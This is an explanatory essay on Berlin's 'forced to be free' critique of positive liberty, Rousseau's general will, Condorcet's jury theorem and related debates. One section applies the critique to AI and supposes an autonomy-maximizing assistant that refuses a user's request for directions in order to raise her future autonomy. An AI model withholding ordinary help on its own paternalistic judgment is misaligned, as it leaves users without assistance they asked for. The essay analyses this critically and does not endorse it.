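# The "forced to be free" critique of positive liberty and AI that promotes human autonomy

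## Negative liberty, positive liberty and the charge of coercion

The "forced to be free" critique is an objection to positive liberty, the idea that people are free when they are their own masters and direct their own lives, and unfree when something alien to them directs their lives. Critics charge that rulers can use this idea to coerce people and then describe the coercion as liberation. The phrase comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, gave the best-known statement of the charge in a lecture at Oxford in 1958, during the Cold War. The critique has recently been applied to AI because some designers want their systems to make users more autonomous, and autonomy is a form of positive liberty.

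### Berlin's two questions

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) examines two of the more than two hundred senses of "freedom" that historians of ideas had recorded, and he distinguishes them by the questions they answer. The negative sense concerns how much room other people leave, or should leave, for a person to do what they are able to do. The positive sense concerns who or what controls the person's actions. For a citizen, the negative question is "How far does government interfere with me?" and the positive question is "Who governs me?"

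Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people with what a person could otherwise do. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air, or who cannot read because they are blind, lacks an ability, but nobody has made them unfree. Poverty is a harder case. Berlin allowed that a poor man may call himself unfree to buy bread, but only if he believes that other people have made the arrangements that keep him poor. Negative liberty also depends on what a person could do regardless of what they want, because if freedom meant doing as one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to wish for less.

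Positive liberty starts from the wish to decide for one's own reasons and to answer for the decision. Speaking for someone with this wish, Berlin wrote, "I wish to be a subject, not an object." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he defined positive liberty in two different ways, as the ability to pursue and achieve one's goals and as self-rule rather than dependence on others. Crowder (2024), in *Isaiah Berlin and Feminism*, thinks that Berlin kept ability separate from liberty altogether. The critique is aimed at positive liberty as self-rule. The self that rules may be a single person, though many theorists have had a nation or a body of citizens in mind.

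The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives an example of someone who has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. A woman drives across town with no traffic or roadblocks in her way and nobody telling her where to go. She takes a detour to reach the tobacconist before it closes because she is addicted to cigarettes. She knows the detour will probably make her miss the train to an appointment she cares about, and she longs to be rid of the craving. She has negative liberty because nobody interferes with her drive, but on the positive view she is unfree because she does not control what she is doing.

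The reverse can also happen. Suppose that a year later she has given up smoking and sets out for the station because she has decided, on reflection, that the appointment matters, but this time the police have closed the road. She is now her own master, which she was not before, but other people are stopping her from doing what she could otherwise do.

In politics, too, people can have one kind of liberty without the other. Berlin imagined a liberal-minded despot who allows his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, so they have plenty of negative liberty but no say in who rules them. (Republican philosophers object that such subjects are still dominated, meaning that they live under a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does.) Conversely, a people that governs itself may choose to do so as sternly as the Spartans did. The classic authors disagree about whether a state should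 try to promote its citizens' positive freedom on their behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberals such as Benjamin Constant and John Stuart Mill thought it should not, while Rousseau, Hegel and Marx thought it should.

### Persuading and overriding

Autonomy is the individual form of positive liberty. It means governing one's life by one's own judgments and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also requires that a person's reasons and motives not be "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces".

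Coercion means deliberately preventing someone from acting or compelling them to act, by force, by threat or by removing options. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A mugger coerces people, but not for their own good. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress is being paternalistic without compelling anyone to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* includes medical cases of this kind alongside seatbelt laws and drug laws, but it defines paternalism more narrowly, as requiring interference against the person's will.

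A friend in the smoker's passenger seat could intervene in three ways. He could try to persuade her by arguing that the train leaves in ten minutes, that she said this morning she wanted to quit, and that her appointment can't be delayed. She can weigh his reasons or reject them, and she keeps control of the car. He could instead override her for her own good, by grabbing the wheel, steering for the station and telling her that he stopped her from buying cigarettes because it was better for her. Or he could grab the wheel and claim that he hasn't stopped her from doing anything, because the real her wanted to go to the station all along and he merely helped.

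The friend who admits that he stopped her and the friend who denies it did the same thing physically, and they may be equally kind. But the one who admits it has to justify preventing something she wanted. He owes her an explanation of why the benefit was worth it, and she can dispute that explanation. The one who denies it thinks she has lost nothing, so he sees nothing to justify. He also discounts her protests, because he thinks they come from a part of her that is not really her.

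Berlin thought this difference decisive. He accepted that being coerced for a good I am too blind to see "may, on occasion, be for my benefit", and he defended compulsory schooling as a curb on freedom that prevents something worse. But he refused to count such coercion as a gain in freedom, because "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that people have really chosen what someone else imposes on them. Mill would have permitted much less coercion. In a passage reproduced in *Paternalism* (2012), a Pomona College course handout, he wrote that a man's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for exercising power over him against his will. One can therefore agree with Berlin that presenting coercion as the person's own choice is fraudulent, and still disagree with him about how often openly acknowledged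 coercion is justified.

What counts as persuasion is also disputed. Setting out Kant's view, Berlin said that lying to people for their benefit, or propelling them towards goals that only the reformer can see, treats them as things without wills of their own. If the friend falsely tells the driver that the tobacconist has already closed, he has neither touched the wheel nor persuaded her in the sense meant above.

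The example also favors the friend who denies overriding anyone, because this driver does wish to quit. He can claim to serve her actual self, the person with the wishes she now has and expresses, even if he has decided for her which of two conflicting wishes should win. If she were instead a smoker who enjoys cigarettes, knows the risks and has no desire to stop, a friend who grabbed her wheel and said that she really wanted to quit could not point to any such wish. Berlin worried most about this second friend, who has to suppose a real self within her, some more rational or better-informed person whose will he knows and she does not.

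### The critique and its setting

The critique starts from the idea that freedom is self-rule, which raises the question of which part of a person counts as the self. Cravings and mistakes are poor candidates, so theorists are tempted to identify the self with its rational part, which may want things the person has never wanted. Someone else, such as a party, a church or a state, can then claim to know what that rational self wants better than the person does. Anyone who accepts this claim must conclude that a person forced to obey is still free, since they are only obeying themselves. People can therefore use a theory of freedom to justify coercion without calling it coercion.

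Crowder traces the paradox to Book I, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract*. The authority there is the general will, the will of the citizens as a body directed at their common good, and a citizen who refuses to obey it will be "forced to be free". Rousseau was writing about small self-governing republics, nearly three decades before the French Revolution, whereas Berlin wrote after two world wars and with the Soviet Union in mind.

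Berlin was born in Riga in 1909, lived through both Russian revolutions of 1917 as a child in Petrograd, and emigrated to Britain with his family in 1921. During a four-month visit to the Soviet Union in 1945–6, he met survivors of a persecuted intelligentsia, including the poets Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those meetings reinforced his opposition to communism and shaped his later work. Oxford elected him to its chair of social and political theory in 1957, and he delivered and published his inaugural lecture, "Two Concepts of Liberty", the following year. The version he prepared for delivery was half as long as the text people now read, according to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*.

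Berlin alluded to the Cold War in the lecture's opening pages, where he told his audience that the dominant issue of their world was an "open war" between two systems of ideas about obedience and coercion. He was blunter in a 1962 television interview, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library has transcribed. He said that people who understand freedom as self-government may come to think the amount of control fairly unimportant, provided that it comes from themselves or from their own nation, tribe or Church. He named the Soviet Union as a state where this view seemed to prevail, and he saw "no possibility of reconciliation" between it and the liberal view.

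Berlin valued positive liberty, although remarks like these have left many readers with the impression that he opposed it. In the lecture he wrote that each liberty seeks "an ultimate value", with an equal right to a place among the deepest interests of mankind, and that in practice people must often compromise between them. Near the end he put positive liberty at the heart of the demands for self-direction that animate "the most powerful and morally just public movements of our time". He objected to what people do in its name. He thought they had used it to excuse taking away both negative liberty and ordinary self-rule, and he blamed two further beliefs that they had joined to it: that all true values fit together in a single scheme, and that a person's true self is something other than the individual with their everyday wishes.

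The misreading of Berlin as an opponent of positive liberty is understandable. The political theorist Nancy Hirschmann, whose work Crowder discusses at length, wants to rescue positive liberty from "the dustbin" into which she thinks Berlin tried to toss it. Crowder answers that Berlin called both liberties ultimate values, so he cannot have thrown either away. Crowder is surely right that Berlin valued positive liberty, but Hirschmann has a case about his emphasis. Berlin treated negative liberty briefly and kindly, spent most of the lecture on how positive liberty had gone wrong, and closed by calling pluralism, with the negative liberty it entails, the "truer and more humane ideal". He later regretted not having made more of the evils that people had used negative liberty to justify, including exploitation under laissez-faire capitalism.

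### Why the question arises for AI

AI assistants now advise very many people, on matters from train times to illness and marriage. The simplest aim for an assistant is to satisfy requests, so the driver who asks for the quickest way to a tobacconist gets it. Some designers also want assistants to strengthen their users' judgment, since an assistant that grants every request may feed cravings that people would rather lose, or leave them unable to manage without it. This aim has the appeal that Berlin recognised in positive liberty, but it also has the problem he identified, because somebody has to decide which of the driver's wishes express her judgment and which interfere with it. Crowder holds that forcing people to be free is mainly a political danger, because the people around us may second-guess our authentic selves but are less able than a government to impose their guesses. An assistant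 has no police force, but it advises a great many people at once under policies that its makers set, and in that respect it is less like the friend in the passenger seat than it may seem to its user.

The limiting case is an autonomy-maximizing assistant, an AI whose objective is to make some measure of its user's autonomy as high as possible over time. Its designer has to choose the measure, and with it an account of what it means to govern one's own life. No level of autonomy is enough for an assistant with this objective. It also counts autonomy over time, so a loss today can be worth a larger gain next year. Refusing to give the driver directions this evening could therefore score well if it made her more likely to have quit by the spring.

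## Rousseau's general will and the citizen who is "forced to be free"

In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau observed that people are born free but live everywhere in chains, and he asked what could make this legitimate. His sentence about forcing citizens to be free is part of his answer. He argued that force could not make it legitimate, because a duty to obey the strongest would end as soon as someone stronger came along. An agreement to become a slave could not either, because a person who gives all his liberty to a master has no rights left against him. The remaining possibility was an agreement among people who all stay free, so Rousseau had to explain how anyone could be free under laws that other people help to make.

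### The terms of the contract

In Book I, chapter 6, Rousseau supposes that people have reached a point where they can no longer survive separately. They cannot create new strength, so they have to combine what they have. But each person relies on his own strength and liberty to survive, and would be foolish to pledge them carelessly. Rousseau therefore wants an association that protects each member with the force of all, and in which each "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before".

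Rousseau's solution is what he called "total alienation", in which each member hands himself and all his rights over to the whole community. Because everyone gives up everything, the terms are the same for all and nobody gains by making them harsh. If people kept some rights, no common judge could settle disputes between them and the public, so each would judge his own case and before long claim to judge every case. Each member also acquires the same right over the others that he grants them over himself, so in giving himself to all he "gives himself to nobody". Rousseau thought the contract differed from slavery because the citizen gives himself to a body in which he has an equal part, rather than to another person.

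Suppose a republic of 101 citizens votes to build a sea wall and charge every household for it. In Rousseau's terms, each citizen helps to impose the charge as a member of the sovereign (the citizens acting together as lawmakers) and owes it as a subject.

### The citizen who refuses to pay

Chapter 7 deals with the citizen who wants the wall but won't pay for it. As a citizen he shares in the general will, but as an individual he also has a particular will, which follows his own interest. He may see his payment as a gift to the others and reason that they will miss the money less than he will. Rousseau thought this attitude would ruin the republic if it lasted. He concluded that the contract must tacitly include a promise that if anyone refuses to obey the general will, the whole body of citizens will compel him to do so. "This means nothing less," Rousseau wrote, "than that he will be forced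 to be free."

Rousseau explained in the same sentence that the condition that gives each citizen to his country "secures him against all personal dependence". Without it, he added, civil obligations would be absurd, tyrannical and open to frightful abuses. If one household could exempt itself from paying, its neighbours would in effect be working for it, and every other household strong enough to refuse would do so too. People would soon live at the mercy of the strongest. The man who refuses to pay still relies on other people obeying the law, because their obedience keeps his richer neighbours from taking his house.

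In chapter 8 Rousseau compared what a person loses with what he gains. He loses natural liberty, the right to whatever he can get by his own strength. He gains civil liberty, which the general will limits, and secure ownership of what he has. Rousseau wrote that one might add moral liberty, which alone makes a man master of himself, because "the mere impulse of appetite is slavery" and liberty is obedience to a law we give ourselves. By this standard the smoker on her way to the tobacconist is a slave. Rousseau then dropped the topic, saying that he had already said too much and that the philosophical meaning of "liberty" was not his subject.

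### A people that does not see its own good

In Book II, chapter 3, of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau distinguished the general will from the "will of all", which is the sum of what citizens want. The will of all includes everyone's private interests, whereas the general will concerns only the interest they share. He suggested that the general will is what remains of the will of all after removing the "pluses and minuses" that cancel one another. For example, a merchant may want a sea wall to begin at his warehouse, while a fisherman wants it to stop short of his mooring. Among many citizens such wishes cancel out, leaving the shared wish that the town should not flood. The cancelling fails when citizens form factions, because the members of a faction all want the same thing. Rousseau wanted no factions or, failing that, many of equal size.

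Rousseau held that the general will is always right but that the people's deliberations can be mistaken, because people always will their own good but do not always see it. In chapter 6 he asked how a "blind multitude" could write a system of laws. He wrote that individuals see the good and reject it, while the public wills the good but does not see it. He concluded that individuals "must be compelled to bring their wills into conformity with their reason", and that someone must teach the public what it wills.

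The teacher is the lawgiver of chapter 7, a founder like Lycurgus, who by tradition gave Sparta its laws. He would have to understand every human passion and feel none of them. He must think himself capable of changing human nature by replacing each person's independent powers with new ones that can be used only with the help of others. (In *Emile*, published the same year, a tutor has comparable power over one child.) But the lawgiver may neither rule nor legislate. Lycurgus gave up his throne before giving Sparta its laws, and Rousseau insisted that only the free vote of the people can turn a proposal into law.

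The lawgiver has no right to use force, and he can't reason with people who would appreciate good laws only after living under them. So he tells them that the laws come from the gods, which Rousseau described as "persuading without convincing". The friend in the passenger seat does the same if he falsely tells the driver that the tobacconist has closed. The people still vote, but with a false belief about who wrote the laws. Rousseau knew that a fraud could do this too, and remarked that anyone can buy an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He answered that only a wise founder's work will last, but the people have to vote before they can see whether it does.

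### The outvoted citizen

Even under good laws, some citizens will lose votes, a problem Rousseau addresses in Book IV, chapter 2. He argues that only the original contract needs everyone's consent, and that those who oppose it remain "foreigners among citizens". Once a free state exists, anyone who chooses to live there consents by doing so, and the majority then binds the rest. Suppose the republic approves its sea wall by 60 votes to 41. One of the 41 honestly thought the wall was a mistake and must now pay for it. Rousseau has to explain how this citizen can be free under a law he opposed.

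Rousseau replied that this question is "wrongly put", because the citizens were voting on whether the wall accords with the general will, not on whether they liked it. The general will is the will of each of them as a citizen, and the count shows that the man who lost was mistaken about it. If he had won, Rousseau wrote in the man's voice, "I should have achieved the opposite of what was my will", and in that case he would not have been free.

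If a driver heading for the station takes a wrong turn, a passenger who points it out is serving her aim, and she has no reason to feel thwarted. The outvoted citizen is in the same position if he cares more about the common good than about getting his way, and if the majority is more likely than he is to be right about what the common good is.

Rousseau treated concern for the common good as part of being a citizen, the "constant will" of every member, rather than inferring it from anything the citizen says or does. This is the impersonation step, which Berlin called monstrous. Rousseau applied it even to punishment, holding that a citizen consents to the laws that punish him for breaking them. In a note, he praised Genoa for putting the word "Liberty" on its prisons and on the chains of its galley slaves, but he gave a more ordinary reason there, that criminals prevent other citizens from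 being free.

The claim that the majority sees better is a claim about evidence, and it has a mathematical version.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a result about majority votes that many scholars now use to interpret Rousseau. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, found three ideas in Rousseau that Condorcet's model shares: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it when citizens try to identify it and vote accordingly.

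Take an odd number of voters, n, who choose between two answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that one particular set of h voters is right and everyone else is wrong is p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), the term from which the proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) starts. Multiplying by the number of such sets, written C(n, h), and adding up every case in which more than half are right gives the probability of a correct majority:

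P = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), for h from (n + 1)/2 to n

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the probabilities that exactly 51, 52, and so on up to 101 of them are right add up to about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the total falls to about 2%.

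A larger electorate is more likely to reach the right answer if p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half. Adding two voters can change the result only if the earlier voters were split by a single vote. Two right votes then correct a wrong majority, while two wrong votes overturn a right one. The correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the reversal, or 1.5 times as likely when p is 0.6. When p is below one half, this ratio is less than 1, so each added pair makes a correct majority less likely. As the electorate grows, the chance of a correct majority then falls towards zero, which *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls the "dark side" of the theorem.

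Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list the assumptions of the classical version. Voters choose independently and are equally competent, a simple majority decides, and there are exactly two options, equally likely beforehand, of which one is correct or better. The favourable result also requires competence above one half. According to the literature review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), voters need not be equally competent if, under independence and some mild conditions, their average competence exceeds one half, although real electorates rarely meet all the classical assumptions at once.

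Even if every assumption holds, the theorem supports less than Rousseau claimed. The 98% is the chance, before the votes are counted, that the majority will be right. After the count, with p at 0.6 and even odds beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 raised to the power of the margin. A vote of 60 to 41 gives odds of over two thousand to one, and the man who opposed the sea wall should probably concede. A vote of 51 to 50 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which is no better than asking one citizen. The 50 who lost would still have a 40% chance of being right, so Rousseau was wrong to say that the result proves them mistaken. He may have partly recognized this, because he recommended that the graver the question, the nearer the vote should come to unanimity. But he also thought a majority of one was enough when the matter was urgent.

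The competence requirement is harder for Rousseau to meet. He called the people a blind multitude, and if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. He thinks citizens become fit to vote by living under institutions that the lawgiver designed. The outvoted man can trust the majority only if that education succeeded, and he has had the same education as everyone else.

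Grofman and Feld explained Rousseau's worry about factions by the loss of independent votes. If the 101 citizens followed three party leaders with equal followings, there would in effect be three voters, and the majority would be right 64.8% of the time instead of 98%. The philosopher David Estlund disputed this explanation in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), an exchange with Waldron and colleagues. He pointed out that a faction can decide its position by an internal majority vote, which would make it more competent than its average member. He was largely right, since three factions of 33 that vote in this way would be right about 96% of the time, against 98% for 99 people voting separately. Estlund thought the more important problem was that members of a faction answer a different question. The fishermen vote on whether the wall is good for fishermen, so counting their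 votes with everyone else's no longer measures opinion about the common good.

Estlund also disputed the idea that Rousseau wanted citizens to be silent. Rousseau wrote that a well-informed people would always find the general will if its members did not communicate with one another. But this means only that silence is sufficient for a good result, not that it is necessary. Deference damages the vote because one citizen copies another's judgment, while discussion can make each of them better informed.

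*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that the theorem does not apply to Rousseau because he took the majority's opinion to constitute the general will, which leaves no independent answer for voters to get right or wrong. This reading would explain why Rousseau sounded so certain that the minority is mistaken, but it is hard to reconcile with other things he wrote. He said that the people is often deceived, and that his argument about the outvoted citizen presupposes that the qualities of the general will "still reside in the majority". If they do not, he added, liberty is no longer possible whichever side a man takes. If the majority can lack those qualities, its opinion cannot always constitute the general will.

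### What "forced to be free" means

Readers have disagreed widely about how sinister the sentence in Book I is. Loveless (2019) recalls in *Forced to be Free* that Bertrand Russell named Rousseau as an ideological forebear of the Nazi Party. Many scholars, however, find the sentence fairly innocent.

On the plainest reading, Rousseau was talking about free riders. The passage just before the sentence supports this, since it describes a man who wants a citizen's rights without a subject's duties. This reading also doesn't need to assume a hidden self, because the man does want public goods such as a sea wall and would suffer if everyone behaved as he does. But it explains only why the republic may make him pay, not why making him pay would free him. A creditor may be within his rights to send bailiffs to a debtor, but nobody would say that the bailiffs had set the debtor free.

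Rousseau's own reason for using the word "free" is that the citizen is secured against personal dependence. On this reading, a person is unfree when he is at someone else's mercy, and the law frees him by holding everyone to the same terms. Loveless develops the idea from the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which people lose their independence as they come to need first one another's help and then one another's good opinion. Loveless thinks the general will was meant to restore that independence by placing the powerful under the same will as everyone else. Rousseau would have disagreed with a rich man who refused to pay for the wall and said he already depended on nobody, since he opened *The Social Contract* by saying that the man who thinks himself master of others is a greater slave than they are.

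The difficulty with this reading is that Rousseau replaces dependence on individuals with dependence on the community. In his chapter on the lawgiver, he wrote that legislation approaches perfection when each citizen "is nothing and can do nothing without the rest". This dependence may protect a man from his landlord, but it leaves him vulnerable if he comes into conflict with the majority.

Other interpreters put autonomy at the centre. The notes to *Autonomy and Happiness in Rousseau's Justification of the State* (2016) include Joshua Cohen, Frederick Neuhouser and John Rawls in this group. On this view, the state is legitimate because it enables people to obey only their own wills, and the compulsion can be understood as returning the refuser to a law that he wills as a rational citizen. Rousseau's line about appetite and slavery and his demand that individuals bring their wills into conformity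 with their reason both support this reading. Affeldt (1999), in *The Force of Freedom*, likewise connects the "forced to be free" sentence with Rousseau's account of how a "stupid, limited animal" becomes a human being with moral freedom.

But a man who pays because he fears the bailiffs has not given himself a law, since fear has only replaced greed as his motive. Years of good laws might teach him to pay willingly, which would be a gain in moral liberty, but Rousseau's sentence is about the compulsion itself. Rousseau also added moral liberty to his account only afterwards, and then dropped the subject. The 2016 article separately objects that the autonomy readings treat the happiness of living in a political community merely as a motive for obeying the state, when Rousseau made it part of what justifies the state.

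Christopher Bertram, a Rousseau scholar, draws a distinction that matters more for Berlin's charge. On what he calls the democratic conception, the general will is whatever the citizens decide together in their assembly. On the transcendent conception, it is their common interest, which exists apart from what any of them actually wants. If the general will is transcendent, somebody outside the assembly might know it better than the citizens do, and a group that claims such knowledge, as the Jacobins later did, can do without the vote. If it is democratic, nobody can claim to know it better than the assembly, but then the outvoted citizen has lost a vote without being mistaken about anything.

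Rousseau held that the people can be deceived about the general will, so it must be something more than their decision. Yet he also held that nobody can represent the people's will, and that only a free vote can give assurance that one person's will agrees with the general will. He seems to have believed in an independent standard and to have allowed only the assembled citizens to judge what it required. A dictator or a party that claimed to know the general will without asking the citizens would be breaking his rules.

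Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free" is therefore best read as meaning secured against dependence, since that is the reason he gave and it fits the free rider he had just described. This reading does not imply that the free rider secretly wants to pay. Rousseau made that kind of claim three books later, about the honest citizen who loses a vote, and Berlin's charge fits that passage better than the "forced to be free" passage.

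### Constant's objection

Benjamin Constant, a liberal writer and politician who lived through the French Revolution, rejected Rousseau's claim that a man who gives himself to all gives himself to nobody. Berlin repeated Constant's objection in his lecture that a sovereign made up of everybody may still oppress one of its members. In his *Principles of Politics* (1815), Constant also argued that "all" never act together. A few people collect the money and command the soldiers in the name of all, so the citizen who has given himself to everyone is under the power of those few.

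Rousseau had claimed that the sovereign need not give its subjects any guarantee, because a body cannot wish to hurt all its members, and he promised to show later that it cannot hurt any one of them. In Book II, chapter 4, he tried to do so by arguing that a general will must come from all and apply to all, so that whoever votes for a burden votes to bear it himself. The republic may charge every household for the sea wall, but it may not, as sovereign, vote to flood one farmer's field to save the rest. The farmer would then be one party to a dispute and the public the other, and the majority's will would be merely an external will imposed on him. Rousseau said that when the people of Athens voted honours and penalties for particular men, they were acting as a magistrate, not as sovereign. The sovereign also may not burden one subject more than another, or impose any restraint that is useless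 to the community. He held that a people can transfer its power to the few who act in its name, but never its will, and that a people ceases to be one once it has a master.

These limits are real, but they still leave a good deal of room for oppression. Rousseau allowed laws that create classes of citizens with different privileges, as long as the law names no individuals. A law that closes every workshop on Sundays applies to everyone, but it most burdens those who already rest on Saturdays for religious reasons. Rousseau could reply that such a law burdens citizens unequally and so is not a true act of the general will. But he also made the sovereign "sole judge of what is important" for the community to control, and he denied that any fundamental law, even the social contract, could bind the people as a body. His limits describe how a legitimate assembly would behave, but nobody has the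 authority to stop an assembly that behaves otherwise. A man who keeps his Sabbath on Saturday and opens his workshop on Sunday might say that the majority has abandoned the general will, and by Rousseau's own account he might be right, but he would still be fined.

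## Berlin's steps from self-mastery to coercion

Rousseau told the outvoted citizen that he had misjudged his own will. Berlin believed that later rulers had said much the same to people who never had a vote, and in his lecture he tried to explain how a theory of freedom could lead them to say it. His explanation, packed into a few paragraphs, has seven steps, which the example of the smoker driving across town can illustrate.

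1. A person wishes to be her own master. The driver wants her decisions to depend on her, and not on her husband, her employer or the police. So far, only other people could be her masters.
2. She divides herself into a part that rules and a part that obeys. Nobody has ordered her to the tobacconist, but a craving is taking her there, so she says that she is a slave to it. Berlin accepted that people who overcome a craving do feel one part of themselves bringing another to heel.
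3. She calls the ruling part her real self. Philosophers have variously identified this part with reason, with a "higher nature" and with the self that calculates what will satisfy it in the long run. The craving now counts as something that happens to her, and giving in to it no longer counts as her choice.
4. The real self may expand into something larger than the person, such as a tribe, a church, a class or a state. A minister can then say that the driver belongs to a nation, that the nation wants healthy citizens, and that its will is her own higher will. Punishing her then looks like self-discipline on the nation's part. The argument can do without this step, because a ruler can also coerce people in the name of their individual reason.
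5. Someone else claims to know what the real self wants better than the person does. Until now the driver has been judging her own wishes. An official now does the judging, and he extends it to people who feel no inner division, such as the driver's neighbour, who enjoys smoking and has no wish to stop.
6. The official treats what the neighbour would choose if she were more rational as what she does choose. This is the impersonation step. It supplies the consent that she never gave.
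7. The official concludes that he has not coerced her. If he closes the tobacconist, he has carried out her own decision, and her protests express only the part of her that does not count.

The meaning of mastery changes a good deal between the wish to be one's own master and the division of the self. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty* in the London Review of Books, points out that being your own master is very different from mastering your self, and that Berlin sometimes conflates the two. A woman whose husband controls her money and a woman who cannot stop smoking may both say that they are not their own masters. Restraining the husband would free his wife, but the smoker needs something in herself to change. Because both women describe their trouble in the same words, someone who sets out to change the smoker can claim to be freeing her, just as someone who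 restrains the husband frees his wife.

Calling a desire "real" also involves a judgment. The driver's craving is as real as her wish to be rid of it, and when she calls only the wish her real self, she means that she should follow it. She may reasonably decide that about herself. But when the official decides it about her neighbour, he is choosing among another person's wishes while seeming only to describe who she is. Berlin concluded that anyone who manipulates the definition of a person enough can make freedom mean whatever he likes.

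### Vaccination and the unsafe bridge

Berlin distinguished three claims people may make when they coerce others for their own good. Suppose a health officer vaccinates a man who is struggling to get away during a smallpox outbreak. The officer may say, "This is good for you," "You would not resist if you were rational," or "You have already chosen it."

If the officer says vaccination is good for the man, the officer is talking about the man's health. The officer may well be right, but the man still doesn't want the vaccine, so the officer has to explain why the benefit is worth holding him down. He would need to show that the disease is dangerous, the vaccine is reasonably safe, and persuasion or quarantine would not have been enough.

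If the officer says that the patient would not resist if he were rational, he is talking about an imaginary patient who reasons better than this one. Again he may be right, but the actual patient has not accepted the vaccine, just as a man who would buy a house if he were richer has not bought it. The officer is still overriding the patient in front of him and owes him a justification.

Everything the man says and does contradicts the claim that he has already chosen vaccination. The officer can maintain this claim only by attributing the man's words and struggles to a lower self, and then nothing the man does could count as evidence against it. Like the friend who grabbed the wheel and denied stopping the driver, the officer sees no loss of freedom to justify, and so no reason to look for a gentler method.

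Berlin allowed that coercion may even increase a person's liberty overall. If the vaccinated man survived an epidemic that would otherwise have killed him, he would have lost some liberty but gained more. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham reasoned similarly when he insisted that every law infringes liberty, even a law that increases the total. In his 1962 interview, Berlin gave two adequate reasons for controlling people, which were to provide other goods they need, such as security or peace, whether or not they want them, and to protect the freedom of others. Compulsory vaccination could qualify on both counts, since an unvaccinated man can infect his neighbours.

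Mill's example of an unsafe bridge is harder to classify. A man is about to step onto a bridge that is close to collapse, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man cannot wish to fall into the water. This comes close to saying that the man has already chosen to be pulled back, even though Mill was one of the great defenders of negative liberty. Berlin rejected the definition of liberty Mill used here. By Berlin's definition, the bystander does interfere with the man, though briefly and for an excellent reason.

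Even so, the bystander has a much better claim to be serving the man's will than the official has to be serving the smoker's. The man already wants to stay out of the river and is mistaken only about the bridge. The bystander can also check his judgment within a minute by explaining the danger and letting go. Mill thought that once the man has been warned, others should leave the decision to him unless disaster is certain.

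Many refusals of vaccination fall between the cases of the bridge and the tobacconist. A man who refuses because he has heard that the vaccine causes smallpox resembles the man at the bridge, since he wants to stay healthy and has a fact wrong. But there is time to tell him the truth, and he may listen and still not believe it. A man who refuses on religious grounds may have all his facts right. The officer can imagine him consenting only by imagining him with different values, and the consent would then be someone else's. Berlin did not say how much a person's will can be corrected before it stops being theirs.

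### Rule by those who know

Berlin named the fifth part of his lecture after the temple of Sarastro, the wise priest in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Sarastro has taken Pamina from her mother for her own good, and he tells her that he will not force her to love but will not set her free. Berlin wanted to know how philosophers who began by asking individuals to rule themselves had ended up with a wise man like Sarastro ruling everybody.

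The thinkers Berlin called rationalists began with a practical problem. If one farmer is entitled to live by his own reason, so is his neighbor, and both may want the same water. They held that every genuine question has one true answer and that true answers cannot conflict. They concluded that some set of laws must give each farmer all the freedom a rational being could claim. Rational people would accept such laws, so the laws would not restrict them.

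Berlin explained the appeal of this idea with the example of a schoolboy learning mathematics. At first the theorems are obstacles imposed by an outside authority. Once he follows the proofs, he sees that the theorems must be true and no longer wishes they were different. Likewise, a musician who has absorbed a score does not experience it as an order from the composer. If laws were like theorems, citizens who understood them would not feel thwarted by them.

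The comparison works only if the boy follows the proof himself. If he recites the theorem because he fears the teacher, it remains as alien to him as before. But Berlin found a long line of thinkers, several of them liberals, who applied the idea to people who had not worked through the reasoning themselves. Spinoza wrote that children who obey orders given in their own interest are not slaves. Locke thought that a law that keeps us away from bogs and precipices hardly deserves to be called confinement, and Burke presumed that every rational creature consents to the order of things.

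Immanuel Kant had strong reasons to resist this. As Berlin presented him, Kant thought that values exist because people freely will them. No value therefore stands above the individual, so a reformer cannot appeal to a higher value to justify overriding someone. Kant called paternalism "the greatest despotism imaginable". He also denied that there are experts in morality, because knowing why they ought to act as they do makes people free, and nobody can know that on another person's behalf.

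In politics, however, Kant conceded that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve it as a rational being. Berlin thought that this "opened wide" the door to the rule of experts. A legislator cannot ask everyone about every law, so he consults his own reason and assumes that everyone else's would agree. If some citizens object, he infers that they are to that extent irrational and that reason must restrain them. It doesn't matter to him whether that reason is theirs or his, since he assumes reason is the same in everyone. On this reasoning, even a prisoner cannot complain of losing his freedom, because his sentence counts as proof that he ignored his own reason.

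Kant's 1793 essay, which attacked paternal government, gives this reading some support, though not all that Berlin needed. In it, Kant introduced the test of possible agreement as a limit on legislators, who may not pass a law to which a whole people could not agree. He added that a people must regard a law as just if they could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse their consent when asked, but he did not say that objectors need re-education.

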